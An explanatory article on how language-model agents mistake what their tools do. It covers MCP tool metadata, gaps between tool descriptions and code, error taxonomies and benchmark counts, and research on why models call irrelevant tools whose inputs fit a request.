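# How language-model agents mistake what their tools do, and how mistaken calls can be caught before they run

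## What is a tool to a language-model agent, and what does it mean to mistake one?

By itself, a language model can produce text but cannot look up an order, send an email or delete a file. Developers give it those abilities by connecting it to tools, which are functions, web services and shell commands that ordinary software runs when the model calls them. A language-model agent is a model that runs in a loop with these tools. It selects an action, receives the result and selects another, until it has an answer or the software around it stops. Examples include coding assistants that search and edit a repository, and customer-service systems that can issue refunds.

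For most of its tools, an agent has only a name, a few sentences of description and a list of inputs. A call can therefore do something other than what the agent intended. Sometimes the software rejects the call and the agent tries again. At other times the call transfers money or changes a file, and the agent continues as if nothing had gone wrong.

### The tool-call loop

Anthropic and OpenAI document the loop in nearly the same terms. Anthropic's *How tool use works* presents it as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the shape of their inputs and outputs, while the model decides when and how to call them. OpenAI's *Function calling* illustrates the loop with a question about the weather in Paris:

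1. The application sends the model the user's question together with a list of tools. One of them has the name `get_weather` and takes a location.
2. The model reads the list as text. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the head of a conversation, in a syntax on which it has trained its models.
3. The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments: `get_weather`, with Paris as the location.
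4. The application takes the arguments out of the request and runs the implementation, the code behind the tool.
5. The application sends the result back to the model, which either answers the user or emits another call.

The model never runs a tool itself. It emits a request and separate software acts on it, even for tools such as web search that Anthropic executes on its own servers. A call therefore always exists as data before it has any effect, and every method of catching a mistaken call before it runs depends on this.

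### What the Model Context Protocol adds

In the simplest arrangement, one team writes both the application and its tools, and can adjust each to fit the other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets applications also offer a model tools written by people outside that team. These tools come from many independent servers, which are programs that make tools available, either on the same machine or over the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) calls the application that contains the model the "host" and the connectors inside it "clients". In the announcement of its July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits.

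The two most important requests for tools are `tools/list`, which a client sends to get a server's list of tools, and `tools/call`, which it sends to run one of them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition includes a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs with their names and types. The tools available to an agent may change over time.

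Each client communicates with exactly one server, and the host coordinates them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that servers should not be able to inspect one another. This isolation protects the user's data, but it also means that a server's developer usually writes a tool description without knowing which other tools will be offered alongside it. Tool names need only be unique within one server, so two servers may both offer a tool named `search`, and the specification advises hosts to add a prefix to tell them apart.

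Since the July release, the protocol itself keeps no session between calls. If a server needs to store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it returns an identifier that the model must include in later calls. The model therefore handles some of the bookkeeping that software used to do without it.

### What the model sees and what runs

Before calling a tool, the model can see only its metadata, not its implementation. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, list four parts of this metadata: the server name, the tool name, the description and the parameter schema. According to Anthropic's documentation, when developers define their own tools, Claude gets the schema and the returned result, but never the code.

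Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, write a tool as a pair, T = (D, C), where D is everything the model can read about the tool and C is its code. They describe a visibility gap, in which the model plans from D but the effects of a call depend on C. In one of their examples, a tool described as a weather query also stores the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A call to this tool can have the right name and a valid argument and return the right temperature, while nothing in the exchange reveals the other actions. MCP has no built-in way to compare D with C, and Shi and colleagues found that the two were inconsistent in about a tenth of the tools they examined.

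The protocol lets servers attach annotations to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, and whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments. Reliable annotations would prevent many mistakes. But in a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes every annotation as a hint and concedes that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files. The defaults treat a tool without annotations as one that writes, may make destructive changes and is unsafe to repeat. Many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

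A model can learn about a tool from training as well as from metadata. For a handful of common tools, such as the shell and the text editor, Anthropic publishes a standard schema and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with it. The company says that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom equivalents, though its documentation gives no figures. The model has had no such training on a tool that a shop's developer wrote last week, so it presumably fills the gaps with what tools of that name usually do. OpenAI advises developers to imagine an intern who has only the text the model gets, and to add to the prompt the answers to any questions the intern would need to ask before using the function correctly.

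### A shop with four tools

In an invented example of the gap, a small online shop gives its customer-service agent four tools. The agent sees the first three columns of the table but not the last.

| Tool | Parameters | Description | What the implementation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `find_order` | `order_id` (text) | Finds an order and returns its status and its amount in cents. | Looks up the order; an order for $49.99 comes back with the amount 4999. |
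| `cancel_order` | `order_id` (text) | Cancels an order. | Cancels the order and automatically refunds the customer in full. |
| `refund_payment` | `order_id` (text), `amount` (number) | Refunds a customer for an order. Amount in dollars. | Sends that many dollars to the customer and records the refund on the order. |
| `transfer_funds` | `account` (text), `amount` (number) | Transfers money from the shop's account to another account. Amount in dollars. | Makes the transfer; the order records stay as they were. |

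The description of `cancel_order` doesn't mention the automatic refund. The omission need not be malicious. A developer may have added the refund later, to save the staff a step, and not updated the description. The other descriptions are accurate but still leave room for error, because `find_order` returns cents and `refund_payment` takes dollars. The parameter schema declares the amount as a plain number, so 4999 and 49.99 are both valid. An agent that uses these tools in sequence can refund a customer twice, with one refund a hundred times too large.

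### What counts as a mistake about a tool

An agent mistakes a tool when the operation it believes it is requesting differs from the operation that runs. "Believes" is shorthand here and implies no view about the minds of language models. The evidence for the belief is what the agent writes before the call and what it does afterwards. If the shop's agent calls `cancel_order`, which also issues the refund, and then tells the customer that the refund is still to come, it has mistaken the tool for one that only cancels the order.

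This gap differs from the one Shi and colleagues measured between a tool's description and its code. An agent can misread an accurate description. It can also be right about a tool that is poorly described, for instance because it learned what the tool does from an earlier call.

An agent can make similar-looking bad calls without misunderstanding what the tool does. It may misunderstand the user, issuing a refund when the customer wants an exchange, even though it knows that `refund_payment` issues refunds. It may disobey an instruction, calling `cancel_order` without asking when the shop requires staff approval for every cancellation. It may also make a malformed call, which doesn't fit the tool's schema, for example by leaving out the amount of a refund. A server can reject a malformed call by checking it against the schema, whatever the user or agent intended.

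It can be hard to tell from a log of calls alone whether an agent misunderstood a tool or made some other mistake. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models deal with errors in tool calling, has a class for choosing an existing but unsuitable tool. It traces such choices either to a wrong goal or to a misunderstanding of how to use the tool, but the call may be identical in both cases. The classification prompt of *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on MCP servers that change over time, assigns each run to exactly one of six categories. It has separate categories for schema violations, inappropriate choices of tool, and calls with the right tool and format but wrong values. The last of these would include both an agent that sends cents to `refund_payment`, which may well have misunderstood the tool, and an agent that mixes up two customers, whose mistake is not about the tool.

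"Category mistake" has no settled technical meaning in this literature. Here it means calling a tool as if it performed a different kind of operation, such as mistaking a write for a read. For example, an agent makes a category mistake if it calls `cancel_order` to find out whether a customer can still cancel. Entering a refund in cents instead of dollars is a different kind of error, because the agent knows it is making a refund and is wrong only about the amount. The boundary is not sharp, since one could regard a cancellation that also pays out money as a single operation with a larger effect than expected, or as two operations, only one of which the agent knew about.

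### Effects, conditions and failures

A side effect is a change that a tool makes to the world besides returning its result. `cancel_order` has two: it changes the order's status and issues a refund. Side effects also make some errors hard to interpret. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that a timeout does not prove that the operation did not go through. If a call to `refund_payment` times out, the money may already have left the account, and an agent that calls again may refund the customer twice.

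A precondition is what must be true before a call for it to do what the agent intends, and a postcondition is what must be true afterwards if it did. For `refund_payment`, the precondition is that the customer has paid and has not yet been refunded, and the postcondition is that the customer has received the right amount, once. Both terms come from the study of program correctness. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) applies them to coding agents, which often make calls whose preconditions are false, as when an agent imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. The paper distinguishes such calls from flawed code that runs without errors but fails the task.

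The agent in the import example knows what an import does but is wrong about the repository. When a precondition is undocumented, ignorance of the tool and ignorance of the world are hard to separate. For example, an agent that does not know that `cancel_order` has already refunded the customer has no reason to check for an earlier refund before it calls `refund_payment`.

Ordinary metadata has no fixed place for these conditions. Babu and Iyer (2026) observe in *Contract2Tool* that a schema describes how to call a tool, but not when the call is appropriate or what state it produces. They propose giving each tool a contract that lists its preconditions, effects and risk level, an idea they trace to STRIPS and PDDL, two formalisms from classical AI planning. A developer can also write a precondition into the tool's description. But *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks the constraints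 on a program's calls to a model by how firmly the program upholds them, and constraints that appear only in the prompt rank lowest. Constraints that code checks rank higher, and those that the model cannot violate, for example because the developer never gave it the tool, rank highest. By that ranking, a condition such as "only for orders without an earlier refund" is a weak safeguard until somebody writes a check for it.

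A clean failure is a mistaken action that the software refuses or that raises an error, so the agent can recover. In a typical case from the MCP specification, a request with a past departure date returns the current date and an error message that the departure date must be in the future. A silent failure is a mistaken action that takes effect without raising an error. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026), which builds an evaluation on this contrast, gives the example of an agent that replaces lines 40 to 52 of a file after the file has shifted by one line. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In the shop, an agent that pays a customer back with `transfer_funds` gets a confirmation of the transfer, but the order record shows no refund, so the customer may be refunded again.

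Althoubi can count silent failures because the evaluation specifies the correct effect of every action before anything runs. In ordinary use, nobody does this. Althoubi's proposed check uses only the text of the action and the local environment. It has no access to the model's intent and does not test whether the intended change is the right one. A call to `cancel_order` may do exactly what its code prescribes and look like a success in every log, yet still be a silent failure because the agent meant to do something else.

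## What kinds of mistake do agents make about tools, and how common is each?

An agent makes several assumptions when it calls a tool. When the shop's agent issues a refund, it assumes that `refund_payment` is the right tool, that the amount is in dollars, that the customer has paid, and that a confirmation means the money is on its way. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong on its own. Researchers have carefully counted some of the resulting mistakes, mostly those that show up in a log or lead to a wrong answer. There are no figures for others, including some of the most damaging.

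### Seven beliefs that can be false

The table lists seven beliefs in roughly the order a call depends on them, each with an invented example from the shop. The order is for clarity and does not come from a published taxonomy.

| The agent is wrong about | Example | Category mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool or provider this is | A courier's server also offers a `find_order`, and the agent looks for a customer's payment there. | Only if the other tool does a different kind of thing |
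| What operation it performs | The agent calls `refund_payment` to find out how much the customer would get back. | Yes |
| What else it changes | The agent calls `cancel_order` without knowing that it also pays a refund. | Borderline |
| Which objects or environment it reaches | The agent cancels orders in what it takes for a test copy of the shop, but the tool acts on the live one. | No |
| What its inputs and outputs mean | The agent reads 4999 cents as 4,999 dollars. | No |
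| What must hold first | The agent refunds an order before the customer's payment has cleared. | No |
| Whether it worked | `refund_payment` times out after the money has left, and the agent concludes that the refund failed. | No |

The last column is a poor guide to harm. An agent that mistakes the live shop for a test copy may cancel a hundred real orders, even though it knows exactly what a cancellation is.

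One call can also rest on more than one false belief. If `cancel_order` already refunds the customer, an agent that calls it and then issues a separate refund is wrong about what the cancellation changed, and so about whether a refund is still due. Such cases are best classified by the earliest false belief, because correcting it would have prevented the other, but a log may not contain enough information to do this.

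Some researchers have found ways to infer from the log what the agent believed. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, has a category for agents that misinterpret a tool's output. Its checklist covers whether the agent had already received output relevant to the decision that went wrong, and whether a tool error was the main cause. If the agent had the output and the tool worked, the most likely explanation is that the agent misread it.

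Agents can also recognize that a call failed but misjudge why. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) found that when tools broke, agents treated every failure as temporary and retried with slightly different parameters, without working out whether the fault was permanent.

### What the published taxonomies leave out

The seven error types in ToolScan (Kokane and colleagues, 2024) show what worried researchers at the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists them as too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, wrong argument values, and badly formatted output. A program could detect four of these (invented functions, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and bad formatting) by comparing the call with the tool's schema, without knowing what the tool does. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li,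 Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models had largely stopped inventing tools by 2025. ToolScan has no separate type for a tool that exists, accepts the call and does something other than what the agent expected.

Albayaydh and colleagues take a much broader view, merging more than sixty named error categories from 27 papers into six clusters: tool calls and their parameters, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of the measurements themselves. They describe the work as a narrative synthesis and concede that another team might draw the boundaries differently. The merging obscures a distinction that matters here, because it classes both invented function names and wrong numbers of calls as failures to identify the tool. An agent that calls `refund_payment` twice may have identified the tool correctly but been wrong about whether the first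 refund went through.

Their cluster on tools includes "functional hallucination", an action that is plausible in structure but wrong in meaning. This is close to a category mistake, but it covers several of the seven beliefs at once, and the cluster has no category for effects missing from a tool's description.

*Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* sorts failed runs by stage. The agent may use no tool, choose the wrong one (Routing), fail to carry the task through (Workflow), send a bad request (Request/Parameter), mishandle the results (Evidence Use), or hit a technical problem (Runtime). The stages help a developer locate a failure, but they don't distinguish picking the wrong one of two search tools from mistaking a write operation for a read, since both would presumably count as Routing.

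*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks, comes closest to classifying tool-use failures by the agent's beliefs. It lists five kinds of failure. The agent may fail to identify a tool, identify one but never call it, pick one that cannot perform the required function, operate the right tool wrongly, or misunderstand the results, errors or status that the tool returns.

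The next table gives the nearest category in three of these taxonomies for each false belief. The matches are approximate.

| The agent is wrong about | ToolScan | *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* | Benchek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool or provider this is | Invented function name, in part | Routing | Incorrect tool used |
| What operation it performs | None | Routing | Incorrect tool used |
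| What else it changes | None | None | None |
| Which objects or environment it reaches | Wrong argument value, in part | Request/Parameter, in part | Tool used incorrectly, in part |
| What its inputs and outputs mean | Wrong argument name, type or value | Request/Parameter; Evidence Use | Tool used incorrectly; tool output misinterpretation |
| What must hold first | Too few calls, in part | Workflow, in part | Tool used incorrectly, in part |
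| Whether it worked | Repeated calls, in part | Evidence Use, in part | Tool output misinterpretation |

None of the three schemes has a category for undisclosed effects, because the mistake lies in what the agent expected to happen, and the schemes don't record that.

Wrong scope is a little easier to catch. If an agent deletes files from the wrong folder, the path is a wrong argument value, so a scheme that checks arguments can catch the mistake. But the environment is often set in the server's configuration, where the agent cannot see it. A call that cancels an order in the test shop is then identical to one that cancels an order in the live shop. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents on real MCP servers, lists "path scoping" as a typical pitfall of file and messaging tools, but none of its eleven failure categories is for scope.

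The way benchmarks score agents widens the gap. Bandi and colleagues judge a run only by comparing its final answer with a list of facts it should contain, and then diagnose the runs that fail. Benchek and colleagues' grader likewise receives the agent's closing message but not the log of its actions. Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order, unknowingly pays out a refund, and correctly tells the customer that the order is cancelled. The run could pass under either method, and nobody would look for a mistake. So the lack of a figure for undisclosed effects isn't evidence that they are rare. Shi and colleagues found that about a tenth of tools have inconsistent descriptions, which shows how often agents are exposed to the problem, but not how often they act on a false belief because of it.

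### How often is it the wrong tool?

Choosing the wrong tool is the mistake that researchers have counted most often, and the results differ enormously.

MCP-Atlas gives the broadest recent figures. Bandi and colleagues ran 20 models on 1,000 tasks that draw on 36 servers and 220 tools, and an automated diagnosis assigned each failed run one main cause. Using the wrong tool was the main cause in 9.0% of about 6,900 failures, or roughly 3% of all 20,000 runs. Its share of failures ranged from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for Kimi K2.5.

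Bandi and colleagues classify 36.7% of the failures as tool-related and the other 63.3% as "cognitive", but mistakes about tools can fall into either group. The cognitive group includes runs in which the agent misread a tool's response (7.6% of all failures), while the tool-related group includes runs in which the agent never called a tool (10.5%), which needn't involve a false belief about one. Four of the eleven categories could involve a mistake about a tool: wrong tool, malformed parameters, failed recovery from an error, and misread response. Together they make up about a third of the failures. It is unclear how many of those came from misunderstanding the tool, because an agent can also malform a request through carelessness.

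Benchek and colleagues found no tool-use failures in 74 low-scoring APEX-Accounting runs by the three best models, which had 91 tools for tasks such as reading spreadsheets and posting transactions. They used a model to sort the runs into categories that accounting experts had helped to develop. Most were failures of reasoning. In one, Claude Fable 5 accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written authorization and released a restricted balance of $15,000. If the runs were a random sample, the true share of tool-use failures could still be as high as about 4%. The count also depends on how errors are labelled. In the $15,000 case, the agent was wrong about what had to be true before it released the money. If that condition had belonged to a tool that releases funds, the same error would have been a mistake about the tool's precondition.

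In *ToolWeaver*, Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose among nearly 47,000 web services and compared it with earlier methods. They scored each method out of 100 for how often it ranked a relevant tool first. On the most complex tasks, ToolRetriever, an earlier search program for tools, scored 28 when they ran it, compared with 52 in previously published results. ToolWeaver scored 88, so its first choice was still wrong in about one task in eight.

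An experiment on 427 of the MCP-Atlas tasks suggests, by contrast, that choosing the wrong tool does not cause most failures. *Diagnosing Failure Modes in MCP Tool-Using Agents* gave five agents only the tools that each task required, so they could not choose an unsuitable one. It reports "only modest gains" in success, with many failures remaining in how agents continued a task, worded their requests and used the evidence they found.

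Both results can be correct, because the studies differ in at least three ways that affect how much wrong choices seem to matter.

The number of tools is the most obvious factor. An MCP-Atlas task offers between 6 and 37 tools, 15 on average, and the agent needs about 4 of them. ToolWeaver's model chooses from thousands of times as many. Albayaydh and colleagues note that earlier studies of large collections of services generally found more failures as the collections grew larger and more varied. Errors also accumulate over a task. If an agent made three independent choices, each with an 88% chance of being right, it would get all three right only 68% of the time.

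The models also differ in ability and in how they choose tools. Bandi and colleagues tested commercial models and large open ones that read descriptions of the available tools. ToolWeaver's main results come from Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model that Fang and colleagues trained to produce a short code for each tool. Its wrong choices are therefore largely failures to recall the right code, and less like the mistakes of an agent that misreads a description. The software also restricts the model to the codes of real tools, so it can't invent a tool, and any error at that step appears as a wrong choice.

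The studies also score mistakes differently. The ranking score measures only the choice of tool, so a wrong choice counts even if it would not have spoiled the answer. Fang and colleagues count only the first error in each failed run, and they look for types of error in a fixed order. An agent selects a tool before it fills in the arguments and interprets the result, so this method will tend to pick up wrong choices rather than later mistakes. MCP-Atlas gives full credit to an agent that reaches the right answer by an unusual route, so it never counts a wrong choice that the agent later recovered from.

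The modest gains are about what MCP-Atlas's diagnosis of failures would predict. Muse Spark, the best model in the study, failed 178 of the 1,000 tasks, and MCP-Atlas attributes 8.9% of those failures to choosing the wrong tool. If choosing the right tool had turned all of that 8.9% into successes, Muse Spark's pass rate would have risen by 1.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's would have risen by less than half a point. These estimates are only a rough guide, because a shorter list might also help in other ways, for instance by prompting an agent to call a tool when it otherwise would not have.

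The experiment with only the required tools shortened the list for the same agents on the same tasks, but MCP-Atlas lists have at most 37 tools to begin with. No study here covers the range from a dozen tools to thousands with the same model and scoring, so we can't say how much each difference contributes. For now, the safest reading is that wrong choices are a small part of what goes wrong when a strong model has a dozen or so tools, and may be a much larger part when a small model has thousands.

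The modest gains also do not show that agents understand the tools they are given. Removing the wrong tools from the list prevents the agent from choosing them, but the agent can still be wrong about everything else in the first table. If a shop gave its agent only `cancel_order`, the agent could not choose the wrong tool, but it would still not know about the refund. *LiveMCP-101* (2025), an earlier benchmark, suggests that these other mistakes are often the problem. It lists wrong tool selection as one of seven kinds of error, but found that the most common were semantic errors, in which the request is correctly formatted but its content is wrong.

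### Do tool-call errors make agents fail?

Counting mistakes does not show how much they matter, since an agent can recover from them. Li and colleagues looked for a link between errors and success in Toolathlon, the benchmark introduced in *The Tool Decathlon*. Toolathlon has 108 tasks across 32 applications, and a script checks their final state after each run. The models tested date from 2025, and the best completed 38.6% of the tasks.

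Li and colleagues counted calls to tools that do not exist and errors that tools raised while running. Across models, they found no significant correlation between overall success and the frequency of errors raised while running. Within most models, however, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. They take this as a sign that misunderstanding a tool hurts performance.

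The correlation doesn't establish this, though it may well be true, because task difficulty could produce the same pattern. A hard task takes more calls, which gives the agent more chances to make an error, and the agent is also more likely to fail it for reasons unrelated to tools. Toolathlon's results fit this explanation, since tasks that took more turns generally had lower success rates.

In APEX-Accounting, scores went up when Benchek and colleagues raised the budget and ran the same tasks again. At any fixed budget, though, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, because harder tasks took more spending and also led to lower scores. Someone who had seen only the fixed-budget figures could have wrongly concluded that spending more lowers scores.

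Reading Toolathlon's errors as misunderstandings that cause failure has two further problems. First, Li and colleagues point out that an error message can help the agent, because it may show how the tool works and let the agent adjust. Second, the errors include only mistakes that the tool reports. If the shop's agent sends 4999 to `refund_payment` as dollars, no error appears, and the run goes into the group without tool-call errors. The comparison therefore misses silent failures, which an agent has the least chance of correcting.

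To find the cause of a mistake, researchers have to change something and see whether the outcome changes. The experiment that gave agents only the required tools did this for wrong tool choices. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) applies the idea more generally. It labels each failed run by its visible symptom, then uses a series of controlled changes to find the earliest stage at which the task goes from solved to unsolved. The symptom can differ from the mistake that caused it. For example, an agent may give a customer the wrong refund total, which looks like bad arithmetic, because it misread the currency several calls earlier.

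*ToolRobustBench* (2026) tests whether such diagnoses are accurate. The benchmark deliberately disturbs chosen stages of tool use, labels the resulting failures by stage, and then repairs the labeled stage. The repair fixed 72.4% of the failed cases, which is good evidence that the labels usually identify a real cause. Because the failures were induced, they don't show how often each kind occurs in ordinary use.

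## Why does a model call a tool that cannot do what was asked?

Sometimes no tool on the list can do what the user wants. Suppose the shop's agent has only `transfer_funds`, and a customer asks for $49.99 back on a particular account. The agent should explain that it can't issue refunds, but the request contains an account and an amount, which are exactly the inputs that `transfer_funds` takes. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also uses a refund and a transfer to introduce this bias, which was measured in five models. The models often called a useless tool when the details of the request fit its inputs, but almost never did so when requests and tools were paired at random.

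### A PlayStation question and a Nintendo tool

In the main example, a user asks whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The model has one tool, `check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale`, which takes only a game title and a region. The user's request supplies both.

Liu and colleagues call this structural alignment. It holds when there is a bijection between the details in the request and the tool's parameters, so that each detail has its own valid parameter, with no parameter left over. The definition does not depend on what the tool does. The Nintendo tool is structurally aligned with the request but semantically irrelevant, meaning that its function does not serve the user's goal.

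Earlier tests of whether models can refuse a useless tool mostly paired each request with a tool drawn at random. A random tool usually has the wrong inputs as well as the wrong purpose. A weather tool cannot answer the PlayStation question, and it also has no input for a game's title. A model that refuses the weather tool may be responding only to the missing input.

### How SABEval separates fit from purpose

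To separate the two, Liu and colleagues built SABEval, a dataset in which every tool is useless for the request but has inputs that fit it. They built it in four steps:

1. They took existing tools from two benchmarks, ACEBench and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) of Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), and replaced each tool's specific subject with a placeholder. A tool that finds basketball players became a template for finding athletes in any sport.
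2. They filled the placeholder with subjects that exclude one another, such as basketball, cricket and handball. The resulting "sibling" tools have identical inputs but cannot do one another's work.
3. GPT-4o wrote at least five requests for each tool. Every request had to name its subject and supply a value for every input.
4. They paired the requests for one tool with a sibling of that tool.

The 101 templates, each with 10 sibling pairs and 5 requests per pair, gave 5,050 cases. Any tool call is an error. Every request names its subject, so the mismatch is evident from the text alone.

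The researchers recorded how often a model's most likely first output was the marker that opens a tool call, which is quicker than generating a full answer. This method could count calls to invented tools, but the researchers read the full outputs for the basic dataset and found none.

They tested three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had fine-tuned for tool use. For the last column of the table, they gave every tool four more inputs and added matching details to the requests.

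| Model | Randomly paired tool | Tool whose inputs fit | Fitting tool with four more inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

Every model made wrong calls more often as the number of fitting inputs grew. Spelling out every detail normally improves a request, but here it makes a wrong call more likely.

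ToolACE and Watt-Tool start from the same Llama model and use the same default instructions, which tell them to point out when no function is suitable. Yet ToolACE called the useless tool about four times as often. Training for tool use therefore seems to change considerably how strong the bias is. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the bias first arises in that training or in the model's general training.

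Sibling tools perform the same operation on different subjects. A model that looks up a Switch game instead of a PlayStation game is wrong about which tool it has, but it has not mistaken a read for a write. SABEval therefore provides little evidence of how often models make category mistakes, such as using `transfer_funds` for a refund. That rate could be higher or lower than the rate for sibling tools.

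### Does the fit cause the calls?

Tools with fitting inputs might also resemble the request in other ways, so Liu and colleagues changed the inputs while keeping the request and the tool's purpose the same. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Its starting rate is higher than before because this experiment used tools with one added input.

| Change to the tool | Inputs in the PlayStation example | Calls by Qwen3-8B |
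|---|---|---|
| None | `game_title`, `region` | 53.4% |
| Add an input | `game_title`, `region`, `include_dlc` | 46.2% |
| Remove an input | `game_title` | 26.1% |
| Replace an input | `game_title`, `include_dlc` | 23.2% |

All three changes reduced the rate in all five models. Replacing an input had the largest effect, with a relative drop of 83% for Watt-Tool. The tool cannot do what was asked in any row, so the difference must come from the inputs.

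Adding or replacing an input also leaves the model without a value that the tool requires, which would be a good reason to decline even if the tool were suitable. Removing an input avoids this problem because the request still supplies everything the tool needs, with one detail left over. Removing an input alone halved the rate, which is the best evidence that fit itself encourages the call. Fit is only part of the explanation, because Qwen3-8B still called the tool in about a quarter of cases without that fit.

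Shared wording between a request and a tool does not by itself explain these calls. Liu and colleagues increased the overlap by moving details out of the tool's inputs and into its description. In one case, a user wants hiking shoes for men and the tool recommends sandals. The altered tool is described as recommending "male sandals" instead of taking the user's gender as an input. This brings the tool's text closer to the request but leaves one fewer input to fill. When the researchers moved four details this way, Qwen3-8B's call rate fell from 83.1% to 57.1%, whereas shared wording alone would have raised it.

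### Two competing pathways

The researchers then looked for the source of the bias inside the models. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another, and a number called an attention weight sets how much they carry between each pair of positions.

Liu and colleagues looked for the links that most affect the choice between calling and refusing. They measured this choice as m, the log-probability of opening a tool call minus that of the most likely opening of a refusal. For a link with weight α, they estimated the effect of cutting it as α × ∂m/∂α, which avoids rerunning the model for every link. They added up the estimates between parts of the prompt, such as the tool definition and the user's request, to compare prompts of different lengths.

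Many links would affect m in any prompt. To find the links that respond to fit, the researchers compared cases in which the model wrongly called the tool with versions in which replacing an input made it refuse. To find the links that respond to purpose, they reversed the sign of m and compared cases in which the model rightly refused with versions that offered the correct tool, which the model called. They kept only the highest-scoring links, 23 of each kind in Qwen3-8B.

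The analysis found two pathways that influence whether a model calls a tool. The structural pathway matches details in the request to the tool's inputs and favors a call, while the semantic pathway compares the tool's purpose with the request and favors refusal. In wrong calls, the structural pathway was stronger and the semantic pathway weaker than in correct refusals. The structural pathway depended heavily on the instructions for formatting a call in the Qwen models, but not in the two Llama-based models.

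When the researchers strengthened or weakened either pathway, the call rate moved in the expected direction. This was partly to be expected, because they had selected the links for their influence on the decision. The links also worked on tool templates that had not been used to find them, which is stronger evidence.

Research on a related problem also suggests that a model can hold relevant information without acting on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines calls that were unnecessary because the model could answer by itself. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state distinguished necessary from unnecessary calls much better than the models' own stated reasoning did, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using the classifier to guide the models cut tool calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by 1.7%.

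### Correcting the balance

Liu and colleagues used their finding to design a correction that requires no retraining. They multiplied the weights in the semantic pathway by 1.1 to 1.5 and those in the structural pathway by 0.5 to 0.9. They chose the exact values on separate data to limit both wrong calls and missed calls to suitable tools.

The correction reduced the average rate of wrong calls from 56.3% to 10.7% across the five models and five versions of SABEval. Accuracy on ACEBench, where suitable tools are available, changed by at most four percentage points. The correction requires access to a model's weights, so developers who use a commercial model through a web service cannot apply it.

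A developer can change the prompt, but this helped less. When the researchers added one sentence asking the model to point out when no tool was usable, the rate of wrong calls fell by 11 percentage points on average. The default instructions for ToolACE and Watt-Tool already contained nearly the same sentence, and repeating it had almost no effect. In the three Qwen models, which lacked the instruction, the average drop was about 19 points. But Qwen3-14B still called the useless tool in 66% of cases with four added inputs.

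Showing the model an example of a correct refusal could increase its errors. With a complete example that included the tool definition, Qwen3-8B's error rate on the basic dataset rose from 30% to 64%. A plain-language summary of the same example made almost no difference. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SABEval's training cases worked best, with error rates of 1% to 4%, though the test cases closely resembled the training cases.

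### Do larger models and reasoning models do better?

The main experiments used small, open models, and the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off. Larger size alone does not appear to reduce these calls. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B, which called the useless tool in 62.2% of the cases with one added input, slightly more often than any of the smaller Qwen models.

On a sample from ten templates, having the models reason before acting, by turning on their reasoning mode, cut wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% in Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% in Qwen3-14B.

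Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that models given an irrelevant tool made more errors when reasoning was on. They gave models 296 requests, each with one irrelevant tool. Turning reasoning on raised the error rate from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B to use tools by rewarding successful runs. Its error rate rose from 54.7% to 63.6% when the training omitted a reasoning step, and to 100% when the training included one.

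The two sets of results probably reflect different mistakes. Yin and colleagues count an error when the model misuses the irrelevant tool or invents a better one. Much of the 36.2% may be invention, because their tools do not need to fit the request, and Qwen3-8B without reasoning called a randomly paired tool in only 0.04% of Liu and colleagues' cases. Reasoning could make a model less likely to use the Nintendo tool but more likely to make up a PlayStation tool. The prompts may also matter, because reasoning models in *The Reasoning Trap* are instructed to think and then call functions.

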